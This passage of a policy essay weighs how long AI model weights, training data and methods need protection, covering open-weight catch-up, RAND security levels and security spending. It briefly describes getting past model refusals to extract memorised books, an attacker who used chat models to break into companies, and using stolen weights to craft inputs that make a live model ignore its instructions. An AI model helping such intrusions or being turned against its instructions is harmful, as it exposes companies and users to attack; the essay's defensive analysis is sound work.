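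Cloudflare counted millions of attempts to exploit the flaws within about a day of their becoming public (DiMolfetta, 2026, *PHP flaws draw millions of hacking attempts amid global push for fixes*). Successful attacks took longer. Two security companies announced successful attacks and then retracted the claims, while several experts found working methods by 25 October (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*). *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) reported real break-ins on 27 October, six days after the patches. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, declined to describe the victims, so the extent of the damage is unclear.

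GitLab, whose software many companies use to store and manage code, also fixed a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. It affected versions released over 12 years (The Hacker News, *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE Across 12 Years*, 2026). Security workers began to call the month "Black October". Besides the PHP flaws, *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) lists leaks of school data, break-ins at public companies, and unauthorised AI agents that banks had found inside customers' accounts. Scribner adds that many organisations had so far avoided massive real-world harm.

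None of these reports traces an attack to GLM-5.3. The PHP case is mostly evidence that defenders with strong models are finding old flaws faster than people can install the patches.

### Would an open Mythos in April have been fine?

Anthropic argues that restricting the model gave defenders time they needed. It says the partners found more than 10,000 flaws before attackers had a similar model, and that releasing the model without safeguards would have made attacks much cheaper for almost anyone. UK AISI warned in July that the shrinking lag between frontier and open-weight models leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

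Lambert based his claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" on what happened after GLM-5.3 was released. He reasoned that if the model was as dangerous as Mythos Preview, its release should have caused the disaster that people had predicted in April. He had in mind statements like the podcast host Rob Wiblin's that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". More than a month after the release, Lambert saw little public evidence of one.

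GLM-5.3 arrived after the defenders' head start, which weakens this argument. September may have been quiet because Mythos Preview was never very dangerous, or because the partners had used their five months well. Attackers may also have needed more than a month to learn to use GLM-5.3, or GLM-5.3 may have been somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview.

The patch counts partly support Lambert. By the end of August, maintainers had patched only 421 of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. Thousands of others Claude had found, many of them not yet reported, were presumably still there for GLM-5.3 to find. If that much open-source software was nearly as exposed as in April and no disaster followed, the open-source patches can't be the main reason there wasn't one. But fixes to the partners' own products may matter more, because so many people depend on those products and companies patch their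 own code much faster than volunteers do. Without a count of those fixes, nobody can say how much safer September was than April.

On 30 October, after the PHP and GitLab news, Lambert conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for what was coming. He now expected a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software, and gave more credit to people who had warned of a turbulent period without predicting catastrophe. He also cited the Firefox study as a reason for calm, because an attacker who has an exploit must still set up a website and get people to visit it. He had expected more attacks all along and still doubted that there would have been a disaster, so his view had changed less than this suggests.

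Releasing Mythos's weights in April would probably have been worse than releasing GLM-5.3's was in September, though we can only guess how much worse. Mythos was a somewhat stronger model, and defenders were less prepared in April.

Others think the restriction was a mistake whatever the danger. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that it kept the best model from most defenders while attackers were getting GLM-5.2, which was nearly as good and which they could run in secret. Doing so takes only a server with eight high-end chips. Saxe would rather give defenders the strongest models quickly, even if some attackers get access too. The complaint is reasonable, since Glasswing left out thousands of organisations, but it supports selling access more widely rather than letting the weights leak. Attackers could also run a leaked copy in secret, which is what worries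 Saxe about GLM-5.2.

In *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren thinks that ordinary hacking no longer needs a leading model. He describes a man with little skill who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He claimed to have permission for his tests, and the two models objected only ten times in more than 1,000 sessions. Keeping Mythos Preview secret made almost no difference for an attacker like this.

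### Secret weights and limited access

Anthropic kept the weights secret and let only selected organisations use the model. Nobody has reported a theft of the weights, so the case provides no direct evidence of what a theft would have done. Because both controls applied at the same time, we also can't separate their effects.

The second control was weaker than "five months of restricted access" suggests. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale on 23 April, 16 days after the Mythos announcement, and Anthropic released a public sibling of Mythos, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, as SecureWorld's *Alert* recounts. Customers could then buy much of the same general ability, and the companies relied on filters and monitoring to prevent its use in attacks. Those safeguards would not have restrained someone who stole a copy of the weights, so the weights still had to stay secret.

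The dates give a rough idea of what a theft would have been worth. A thief who copied the weights on 7 April and had them running a month later would have had 3.7 months before GLM-5.3's weights were due, around 28 August. Two weeks into that period, maintainers had patched only 97 of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported, and the 150 later members of Glasswing didn't have the model yet. A thief who got the model running on 1 August would have had four weeks, and maintainers would already have patched more than three times as many of those flaws.

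Each month of secrecy gave open-source maintainers time for about 100 patches for the flaws Anthropic had reported. If they had worked twice as fast from April, they would have finished as many patches by the end of August as they would have with about four more months of secrecy at their actual pace.

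## Secrets that need years of protection

A model's weights usually stop mattering within a year, because by then a free model can do the same things. But the weights may also contain private facts from the training data, and they can help an attacker find weaknesses in a service that people still use. Both dangers remain after a better model comes out. Developers also have secret training methods, which can outlast any one set of weights.

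### Training data in the weights

As a model learns to predict its training text, its weights end up storing some passages almost word for word, which researchers call memorisation. They usually test for it by giving the model the start of a passage and checking whether it continues correctly. A short match proves little, because many phrases are common. The usual standard is a match of 50 tokens in a row, or about 37 words (Cooper, 2026, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*).

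Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50:

p = p1 × p2 × … × p50

Each factor is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Even a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would have a p of only 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1%. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost completely. It reproduced nearly all the rest of the Harry Potter book when given the first few words.

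Anyone who has the weights can calculate p in a single pass. A customer of a closed service usually can't see the probabilities, and would need about 1,000 attempts on average to get a passage with a p of 0.1%. But people can also get memorised text without stealing the weights. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter book through the Claude 3.7 Sonnet service after getting past the model's refusals. They got only 4% from GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue, but a thief could remove such refusals from a stolen copy.

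Further training can also bring out memorised text. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained three leading models to expand plot summaries into prose. The models then reproduced passages of more than 460 words from books that were not part of this extra training. Before the extra training, GPT-4o had never reproduced more than 26 words in a row.

Liu and colleagues also report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, but Cooper disputes this figure because it counts matches as short as five words. He also objects that the summaries may have given away some of the text. In the tests on authors who were not included in the further training, only 5.6% of the matching words came from passages of more than 50 words. Those passages made up about 3% of an average book, but 69% of one children's novel. Cooper accepts that further training can reveal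 memorised text.

Novels aren't secret, and famous ones probably appear many times in the training data. A private record may appear only once, which makes it harder to recover. But *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) found that an altered copy of a passage can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. Standard methods for removing duplicates leave these altered copies in place. Hospital notes that repeat a patient's history with small changes at every visit could be memorised this way.

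Studies of medical data disagree about the danger. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained models on 10,000 real inpatient records and recovered 3,192 pieces of protected health information, the American legal term for details that can identify a patient. They also read 200 outputs and found 98 cases of other potentially sensitive information, such as diagnoses and family relationships. In separate tests, models retained up to 87% of memorised text after further training on new medical tasks, so a developer can't rely on later training to erase it.

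Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, found much less. They added a random label, A or B, to each of 228,508 patients' coded medical histories, then trained a small model on them. Since the labels were random, the model could only recover them from memory. It scored 0.549 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model they deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients scored 1, so the test can detect strong memorisation. In a separate test, a model trained without the labels was no more likely to produce a depression diagnosis for patients in its training data than for other patients with depression.

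These results are more reassuring for a hospital's own small model than for a frontier model. The model tested had 49.5 million weights, about 57,000 times fewer than Kimi K3, and Li and colleagues found that larger models memorise more.

An attacker can sometimes learn something private without recovering any text. For example, confirming that someone's record was in the data from a study of patients with a rare disease reveals that they have the disease (NIST, 2025). One common way to test for this is to check whether the model predicts that person's record unusually well.

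A medical diagnosis from 2026 may be just as private in 2046, when the model trained on it is worthless. A thief can also keep stolen weights until someone invents a better way to extract the data, much as a spy agency can keep encrypted traffic until it can decrypt it. Weights that contain private data therefore need protection for as long as the data does.

The same applies to military secrets. The Pentagon has discussed letting AI companies train models on classified material, such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, according to The Decoder. Previously, models in classified systems could read such material but not learn from it. Reading a document doesn't change a model's weights, so it doesn't extend how long they need to stay secret. Weights trained on classified material might need to stay secret for the usual 25 years before declassification.

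### Attacks on models still in service

A thief can study a stolen copy to find inputs that defeat the original, such as text that makes the model ignore its instructions. With the weights, the thief can calculate how each small change to an input affects the answer instead of guessing. The thief can also try millions of inputs without the developer noticing.

In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research on open models and concluded that access to the weights can make attacks more successful. They also found no cheap and reliable way to fix a weakness once someone finds it. Extra safety training doesn't hold up well against attackers, and a robust fix would probably require retraining the model, which is expensive.

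These inputs are useful to a thief when the live model controls something the thief wants, such as an assistant that can read a company's email or a program that blocks suspicious payments. The thief doesn't need them to get dangerous answers, because the stolen copy can provide those without any safeguards.

The danger can also extend to models that companies have adapted from the stolen one. *TransferBreaker* (2026) reports that, in tests on speech recognition, attacks built on a public model also worked against privately adapted versions the attacker had never seen. Training an adapted version on attacks built from the public model protected it much better than training it to resist attacks on itself, which left many errors. A developer that knows about a theft could likewise use its own copy of the stolen model to build attacks for training adapted versions. These results may not carry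 over fully to chatbots.

To guard against this kind of attack, the weights need to stay secret until the last closely related model goes out of service. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January 2027 and retires it two years later, but a bank uses an adapted version until the end of 2030. The weights would then need four years of secrecy, even if a free model outperformed the original within months.

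Attackers also find such inputs without the weights, as Ahmed and colleagues did when they got past the refusals of closed models. The developer can add separate filters that the thief doesn't have, or retire the model early. Stolen weights make these attacks easier to carry out and harder to notice, but keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent them.

### Algorithmic secrets

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train or run better models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some are worth more than any single model, because a thief can use them in every model they train later. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the technique before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every chatbot they trained afterwards.

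A method that cuts the computation for training by a factor of three lets a follower build its models about three and a half to five months sooner, by the calculation used earlier for distillation. The lead from a stolen model shrinks to nothing within a year, but the method keeps saving computation on each new model until everyone else has it or something better replaces it.

These secrets are also harder to confine than weights, which a developer can keep on a few guarded servers. A developer's methods are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories. The two highest levels of protection that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe include isolated facilities, government-style background checks, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Most companies would find it hard to do fast research under those conditions.

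A stolen weights file can also reveal some of the methods behind it. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared a model's weights before and after its final training, and searched public documents for those that would push the weights in the same direction. A model trained on 1,000 of these documents sorted news articles with 80% accuracy. Accuracy was 65% with randomly chosen documents and 88% with the real training data. A thief with both sets of weights could find a substitute for some of the developer's data without seeing it.

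The main argument against guarding methods for years is that other people rediscover them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept this, and say that some methods give an advantage for only weeks and others possibly for years. Academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 in seven months, and DeepSeek had a reasoning model about four months after OpenAI.

Those examples probably make rediscovery look faster than it usually is. DeepMind and OpenAI had announced their results, so rivals knew what to aim for. A better way to clean training data leaves no obvious sign, so rivals may not realise there is anything to find. But every developer is looking for ways to save computation, so several may find the same one independently. A reasonable guess is that rivals take a few months to rediscover an idea whose results have been announced and one to three years to rediscover a hidden one, but nobody can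 measure how long undiscovered secrets last.

A stolen method is also useless to someone who can't train models. It matters much more to a state with a strong AI developer than to a criminal group, which would have to sell it.

### A growing gap in computing power

Weights themselves would need longer protection if rivals took longer to catch up, which could happen if the gap in computing power grew. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI.

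The table uses the earlier formula for how long a follower needs to match the leader's current model. The two right-hand columns show the results if better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of 10 or 2.8 a year.

| Leader's computation relative to the follower's | Growth in the follower's computation | Wait if methods improve 10-fold | Wait if methods improve 2.8-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
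| 10 times | Fivefold a year | 7 months | 10 months |
| 100 times | Fivefold a year | 14 months | 21 months |
| 10 times | None | 12 months | 27 months |
| 50 times | None | 20 months | 46 months |

As long as followers keep growing at this rate, even a hundredfold gap gives a lead of less than two years. A three-year lead would need at least a 2,700-fold gap. The lead grows much faster if followers can't get more chips. If their computation stopped growing for a year while the leader's grew fivefold, a tenfold gap would become fiftyfold, as in the last row.

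American export controls could push Chinese developers in that direction, and Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. But Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad or smuggle them in, and may eventually make enough of their own. Epoch AI found that the gap in training computation had grown, but not dramatically, while the lag in ability had stayed roughly constant.

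Two measurements together would show that this condition had arrived. The leader's largest training run would use at least 30 times as much computation as the largest run for an open-weight model, and open-weight models would trail the leader by more than a year on private tests for several releases in a row.

### Models that never go on sale

Leading developers could also keep their best models for internal use. The Cipher Brief opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that such models are the most valuable target for Chinese spies. A Chinese developer could distil a stolen model into smaller ones that need fewer chips, and could also use it to help build its next model.

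Rivals couldn't distil a model that was kept internal. On the earlier estimate, this would delay them by at most three and a half to five months, lengthening the usual ten-month horizon to about 14 or 15 months. Keeping the model internal for two years wouldn't add two years to the horizon, because rivals would continue their own research.

The clearest public sign of this condition would be a developer reporting results from an unreleased model that no model on sale could match six months later. A developer could hide the condition completely by disclosing nothing.

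### An end to open-weight releases

A criminal group that can't train models has to wait until someone publishes one. If developers stopped publishing, this wait could last for years. Suppose a closed model cost $200 million to train, and the group can spend $1 million. If training costs fell fourfold each year, the group could afford to match the model after almost four years. At the faster rate, with methods improving tenfold a year and chips also getting cheaper, it would take about two years. The group would still need people able to train the model.

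The change would hardly affect a state with its own strong developer, because such a state doesn't depend on public releases. So secrets would need longer protection mainly against criminals and weaker states.

Some developers have become less open with their models, and others more so. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but the company later reportedly planned a closed one, then said it would eventually offer open versions. Epoch AI also saw Alibaba leaning towards closed releases. Baidu became more open after DeepSeek's success and published its ERNIE 4.5 model. Each developer's decision matters much less as long as another capable developer keeps publishing.

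The clearest sign would be a full year in which no open-weight model beat the previous best on private tests. That had not happened by December 2026, when the best open-weight model was a month old.

### When AI speeds up research

Each month of secrecy could also become more valuable even if the lead stayed the same length. If AI doubled the speed of AI research, developers would make as much progress in six months as they now make in a year. A model stolen six months before a free model matched it would then be much further ahead of the free models than it would be today.

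A thief could also use the stolen model to do research. If it makes the thief's research s times as fast for m months, the extra progress is roughly

(s − 1) × m months

With a five-month advantage, a thief gains half a month of progress from a 10% speed-up and five months from a doubling of speed. The thief would keep this progress after an equally capable model became freely available. The formula overstates the gain for a thief with few chips, because testing most research ideas requires large experiments.

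In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that these gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. It expected them to become decisive within a few years, which could widen the gap between developers even if their relative computing power stayed the same.

Later evidence from the developers is mixed. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that when it gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed an estimated 46% without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

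Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, according to Decrypt, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview published by The News International on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called the use of AI to help build its successors a major factor in recent gains.

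OpenAI's figures show that AI can do more of the work, but not how much faster the whole company makes progress. Researchers who finish a short task sooner may still have to wait weeks for an experiment. Google DeepMind's October report addresses overall progress more directly, though it is hard to reconcile with what Kavukcuoglu said a month later. AI probably speeds up research somewhat, but there is no good public evidence yet that it comes close to doubling the pace.

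If progress from better methods and data doubled in pace, the change should eventually show up in test scores. On the scale built by Ho, Denain and colleagues, better methods and data add about 0.3 points a year to the best models' scores. If they added 0.6 points over a full year at more than one developer, after allowing for extra computation, each month of secrecy would protect about twice as much of this progress as it does now.

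## How much protection to buy and when to relax it

A single model may need to stay secret for only a few months, but the strongest security takes years to build. The models a developer has when work begins will be obsolete by the time the work is finished, so the spending protects models that nobody has trained yet.

### Short secrets and permanent security

Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months, and each one matters for eight months after training. The January model matters until September, and the May model matters until the following January. When the January model stops mattering, the September model takes its place. In general,

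models worth stealing at any time = months each one matters / months between models

which here is 8 / 4 = 2. With a ten-month horizon, the average would be 2.5. Four months may even be a slow pace, since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had Fable 5.1 on sale by 1 September.

The developer can relax its protection of an old model's weights, but not the security of the whole company, because a thief who misses one model can try for the next. If thieves have a 5% chance of getting each model while it still matters, they have a 54% chance of getting at least one of the 15 models that the developer finishes in five years.

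Suppose the developer decides in January 2027 to build much stronger protection, which takes two years. The model it finished that month stops needing protection in September 2027, 16 months before the stronger protection is ready. Over the following ten years, the same protection covers about 30 models. The developer should therefore base the decision on how dangerous its models will be in 2029 and later, and hardly at all on the model it has now.

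### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale is the usual way to describe how well a developer protects its weights. It sorts systems by the attackers they can probably stop, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Login with a second factor, records of who opened sensitive files |
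| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, encrypted transfers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing |
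| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for copies serving users |

With confidential computing, the chip keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, so someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read it. The higher levels also require several independent layers of defence, in case an attacker gets through one. RAND calls for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

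SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how high a priority the attacker gives to stealing the weights. RAND assumes that the leading state groups can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. A developer could be safe from standard operations for years and then lose its weights soon after a government makes stealing them a top priority.

RAND gives no timetable for reaching each level, but it says that some SL5 measures may take years. It advises a company that needs to climb several levels quickly to start the slow measures while it is still finishing the lower levels. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish took RAND's interim report to mean that some SL5 research could take as long as five years.

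In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible with existing technology. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that some might have parts of SL4. This was an informal guess, since companies don't publish their levels.

### Preparing for SL5 without switching it on

Lisa Thiergart helps lead the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project started in March 2025 that brings together security staff from AI companies, data centres and government. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a target of three to six months.

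The project's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers only the measures that take longest to prepare. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. To defend against such an attacker, it would put all development on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights would sit in smaller enclaves that run only approved software and physically limit how fast data can leave.

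Some of this depends on suppliers:

- Chipmakers have to build in security features before they finalise a chip's design, so a developer must ask for them years in advance. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host computer's processor for some protections, and commercial security designs don't cover physical attacks on the chips.
- Buildings need continuous shielded walls, floors and ceilings, which builders can't easily add to an existing data centre.
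- Staff need thorough vetting, and private companies can't check people as deeply as a government can. The draft leaves open whether private vetting could ever be enough.

The six-month target for switching on SL5 takes up most of a model's eight-month horizon. If a developer waits until final tests show that a model is dangerous, the protection won't work for the first six of those months. To have it working when training ends, the developer would have to decide about six months earlier, using forecasts and tests of unfinished versions.

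Preparation still helps a great deal. Suppose SL5 takes three years to build from nothing, but only six months to switch on if the developer has prepared. A developer that waits until it clearly needs SL5 will finish nine models before the protection is ready, while one that has prepared will finish one or two. The prepared developer may never need SL5, in which case it has wasted the money it spent preparing.

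SL5 suits models used internally better than models offered to customers. The draft's main example is a company close to automating its AI research, which would earn more by using its best model than by selling access to it. Thiergart has asked whether a company could serve customers at SL5 at all.

### How much is worth spending

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published what became a standard model of how much a company should spend on security. In their model, the company loses L if someone steals its information, which happens with probability v if the company spends nothing extra. Spending an extra z lowers the probability, but each dollar helps less than the one before. The company should keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss.

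In a simple version, spending z reduces the probability of theft to v × e^(−kz), where k measures how well the security works. The company then wants to minimise

z + v × L × e^(−kz)

The best amount to spend is ln(k × v × L) / k. As a share of the expected loss v × L, this is

ln(x) / x, where x = k × v × L

The share is zero when x is 1, rises to a peak of 1/e, or about 37%, when x is about 2.7, and then falls. The company should therefore never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss. It should spend less if the security is so effective that a little is enough, and nothing if the security barely works.

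For example, suppose a theft would cost the developer $500 million and has a 10% chance of happening, so the expected loss is $50 million. If every $20 million of security halves the chance, the developer should spend about $16 million, or 32% of the expected loss. This cuts the chance of theft to 5.8%.

These figures are for one model. If the same security protects 30 models over ten years, the total expected loss is $1.5 billion and the upper limit on spending rises from $18 million to about $550 million. A $300 million building would be far too expensive for one model but might be reasonable for 30.

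Gordon and Loeb proved the 37% limit for two broad families of curves, and later researchers found other curves for which the best share is higher. The limit also assumes that the company cares only about its average loss, and a company that especially wants to avoid a rare catastrophe would spend more.

A bigger problem is that security against a state may not improve smoothly with spending. RAND warns that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another. Suppose a full set of defences costs $400 million and prevents an expected loss of $500 million, but half the set prevents nothing because the attacker uses the remaining gap. The full set is then worth buying, although it costs 80% of the expected loss. The 37% limit is more useful for ordinary improvements against criminals than for deciding whether to build SL5.

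### Losses that the company doesn't pay

The victims of an attack with stolen weights are mostly people other than the developer, so the developer's own losses are only part of the harm. In a proposal for IFP, an American think tank, Nevo argues that companies therefore spend too little on protection. His example is a foreign government that hides a weakness in an AI system for use in a future war. The weakness doesn't hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little reason to pay to find it.

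In the earlier example, if the theft would cost everyone a combined $10 billion, including the developer's $500 million, the best amount to spend on protection rises from $16 million to $102 million. The chance of theft then falls from 5.8% to 0.3%. The extra $86 million prevents about $550 million of expected loss, nearly all of it to people outside the company.

Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended their model in 2015 to cover such losses to outsiders. They found that these losses should raise security spending by at most about 37% of the outsiders' expected loss. A company has no commercial reason to spend the extra, so governments would have to require it, pay for it or reward it. Thiergart suggests offering developers that reach a given level of security cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules.

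Nevo wants the US government to start with small secure data centres that run models but don't train them. If developers found after training that a model needed more protection than they had, they could move it to one of these centres. Full-scale SL5 data centres would come later and cost tens of billions of dollars.

Suppose these cost $30 billion, last ten years and serve four developers that each finish three models a year. That comes to $250 million for each of 120 models. If a theft would do $200 billion of damage, the low end of what Greenblatt predicted from publishing Mythos, the spending pays off if it cuts the chance of theft by more than about 0.13 percentage points per model. If the damage would be only $2 billion, the cut has to be more than 12.5 points. The security itself would cost less than $30 billion, since part of the money would buy chips and buildings that the developers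 need anyway.

### The cost to research

Ladish guessed in 2024 that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, though he said he had no well-calibrated estimate. Brundage thinks slower research is a bigger drawback than the direct expense. Some employees can contribute less without access to the weights, and fewer people see each problem when a company compartmentalizes knowledge. Researchers may also leave for a competitor whose security rules annoy them less.

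The draft SL5 standard would change how people work. Researchers couldn't write and run code interactively inside the enclaves, because every program would first need testing and a digital signature. Data above the transfer limit would have to travel on encrypted drives, which might rule out training one model across several distant sites. Thiergart adds that American security clearances take too long for the industry, that many important researchers aren't US citizens, and that few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

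A rough calculation shows when slowing research for security would lose more of a developer's lead than theft would. Suppose a developer is seven months ahead of a rival and has a 10% chance each year of a theft that would erase the lead. Perfect security would save an average of 0.7 months of lead a year. Slowing research by 6% would lose about the same amount. Slowing it by 20% would lose 2.4 months a year, which would be worthwhile only if the yearly chance of theft was above 34%.

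This calculation leaves out the harm that thieves do to other people, which is the main reason for strict security. It also assumes that only one developer slows down. If every leading developer had to take the same measures, none would fall behind the others, though all might lose ground to foreign rivals.

Controls on the weights alone should slow most researchers much less than controls on everything. Brundage suspects that protecting most training methods as well would be too expensive.

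### Would a determined state succeed anyway?

Many security specialists doubt that a company can stop a government determined to steal its weights. Chinese hackers took 22 million records from the American government's personnel agency, including background checks on people with secret clearances. Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's Natanz uranium plant despite its strict precautions, in an operation that reportedly cost around $1 billion. If no defence would stop such an attack, a developer that slowed its research to try to prevent one would still lose its weights.

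Some of the 32 experts RAND interviewed thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the most capable states, while others thought that SL3 would stop everyone. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, so the dispute is no reason for a developer to delay the basic measures.

Brundage replies that weights are unusually easy to guard because the file is very large and few people need direct access to it. He points out that companies already protect encryption keys that billions of people rely on every day and that would be worth billions to a thief. The comparison is imperfect, because a small locked device can hold and use a key, whereas thousands of chips may need the weights at once. But keys are harder to protect in one respect, since they are small enough to leak in a fraction of a second.

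A developer can use the file size to convert the horizon into a limit on outgoing data. Copying a 1.5-terabyte file would take eight months if the data leaving the machines were limited to about 0.57 megabits per second, and by then the model would no longer be worth stealing. For a 12-terabyte file, the limit could be 4.6 megabits per second.

The American government used the same idea in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, an export regulation it soon abandoned. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the text. Approved data centres had to limit how fast data could leave through each connection to controlled weights. Any connection fast enough to extract the weights within six months could offer only a few well-defined functions, such as answering questions.

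RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits are practical. That depends largely on how many people use the model. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so 0.57 megabits per second allows about 18,000 tokens per second, which is plenty for a research team. A service that sends 50 tokens per second to each of 100,000 people needs 160 megabits per second. At that rate, a thief who could hide the weights in the answers could extract the whole 1.5-terabyte file in about 21 hours. A popular service therefore needs to check the content of its output as well as the volume.

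Delaying an intruder at the outer defences is less useful. An intruder who takes two years to get into the company will be too late to steal the model that was new at the start, but will find two newer ones worth stealing. Only obstacles that the intruder has to overcome again for each model, such as the data limit, use up part of the time that model needs to stay secret.

Brundage also argues that companies can share the costs. Governments could pay for better confidential computing, and security engineers could publish tested designs for letting staff use a model without giving them its weights. Each company would then have less to invent. This is a good argument for public spending on research, but every company would still have burdens it can't share, such as hiring guards and working more slowly.

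Even if the most capable states can get into any company, better security still stops criminals and weaker states, and it makes capable states choose their targets more carefully. That possibility is a reason to doubt expensive measures that work only against top-priority attacks, but it is still worth limiting which engineers can copy the weights.

### What to buy first

A developer should start with insider controls and security for unreleased models, because these measures protect a model while its lead is longest. Someone who copies a finished model in its first week can gain up to nine months of advantage. These measures are also quicker to introduce than new chips or buildings.

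The European Union's code for advanced AI, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists useful protections for unreleased models. A developer should keep a register of every device that stores the weights, raise an alarm if someone copies them to an unmanaged device, and decrypt them only into temporary memory. It should check which people and programs have access at least every six months. The code also calls for background checks on people who could access the weights.

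An article in The Cipher Brief points out that Chinese hackers could end up knowing more about unreleased American models than American officials do. It recommends that intelligence agencies warn developers about attempts to steal their research, and that the government make one agency responsible for helping to secure the industry.

| Order | What to buy | Why | When to relax it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
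| 1 | Insider controls and protection of unreleased models | Stops the thefts that give the longest advantage | Not while new models keep arriving |
| 2 | Limits on how fast weights can leave | Uses up the horizon even if other defences fail | When a free model matches the protected one |
| 3 | Post-quantum encryption | Adds almost no cost and protects other data for years | Never |
| 4 | Preparation for SL5 | Takes years, so it can't wait until the need is certain | If forecasts of dangerous abilities prove wrong |
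| 5 | Extra protection for models that free ones have matched | Prevents little additional harm | First |

A developer that already has good insider controls and expects to automate its research soon should instead put preparation for SL5 first, because each year of delay leaves three more models without SL5 protection. Secrets that last for years, such as private training data and some unpublished methods, also need their own protection, whether or not the model keeps its lead.

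### Rules that end protection automatically

Two governments have written rules that stop protecting a model once better ones are freely available. The European one is the Code of Practice mentioned above, which companies can choose to follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Regulators presume that a company following the code is complying with the law, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the obligations took effect in August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later.

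Developers that sign the code promise adequate security for their models. But the Future of Life Institute text exempts a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. For other models, the duty lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

The word "inferior" means that an equally good free model isn't enough to trigger the exemption. The exemption also doesn't specify which capabilities count, how to measure them or who decides. On a general index, the free Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days, so an evaluator who used only that index could end the protection soon afterwards. An evaluator who looked at each dangerous ability could decide differently. GLM-5.3, for example, was much weaker than Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws, so Mythos 5 should have kept its protection.

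The code makes a more careful comparison elsewhere, when it lets developers skip some safety assessments if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. The new model can't score meaningfully higher on tests of general ability or of the specific danger, and the developer has to allow a safety margin for uncertainty. If the older model later stops qualifying as a safe comparison, the developer has six months to find another or do the full assessment. Adding the first two requirements would improve the security exemption, but adding a six-month grace period would not, because it could last for most of a model's horizon.

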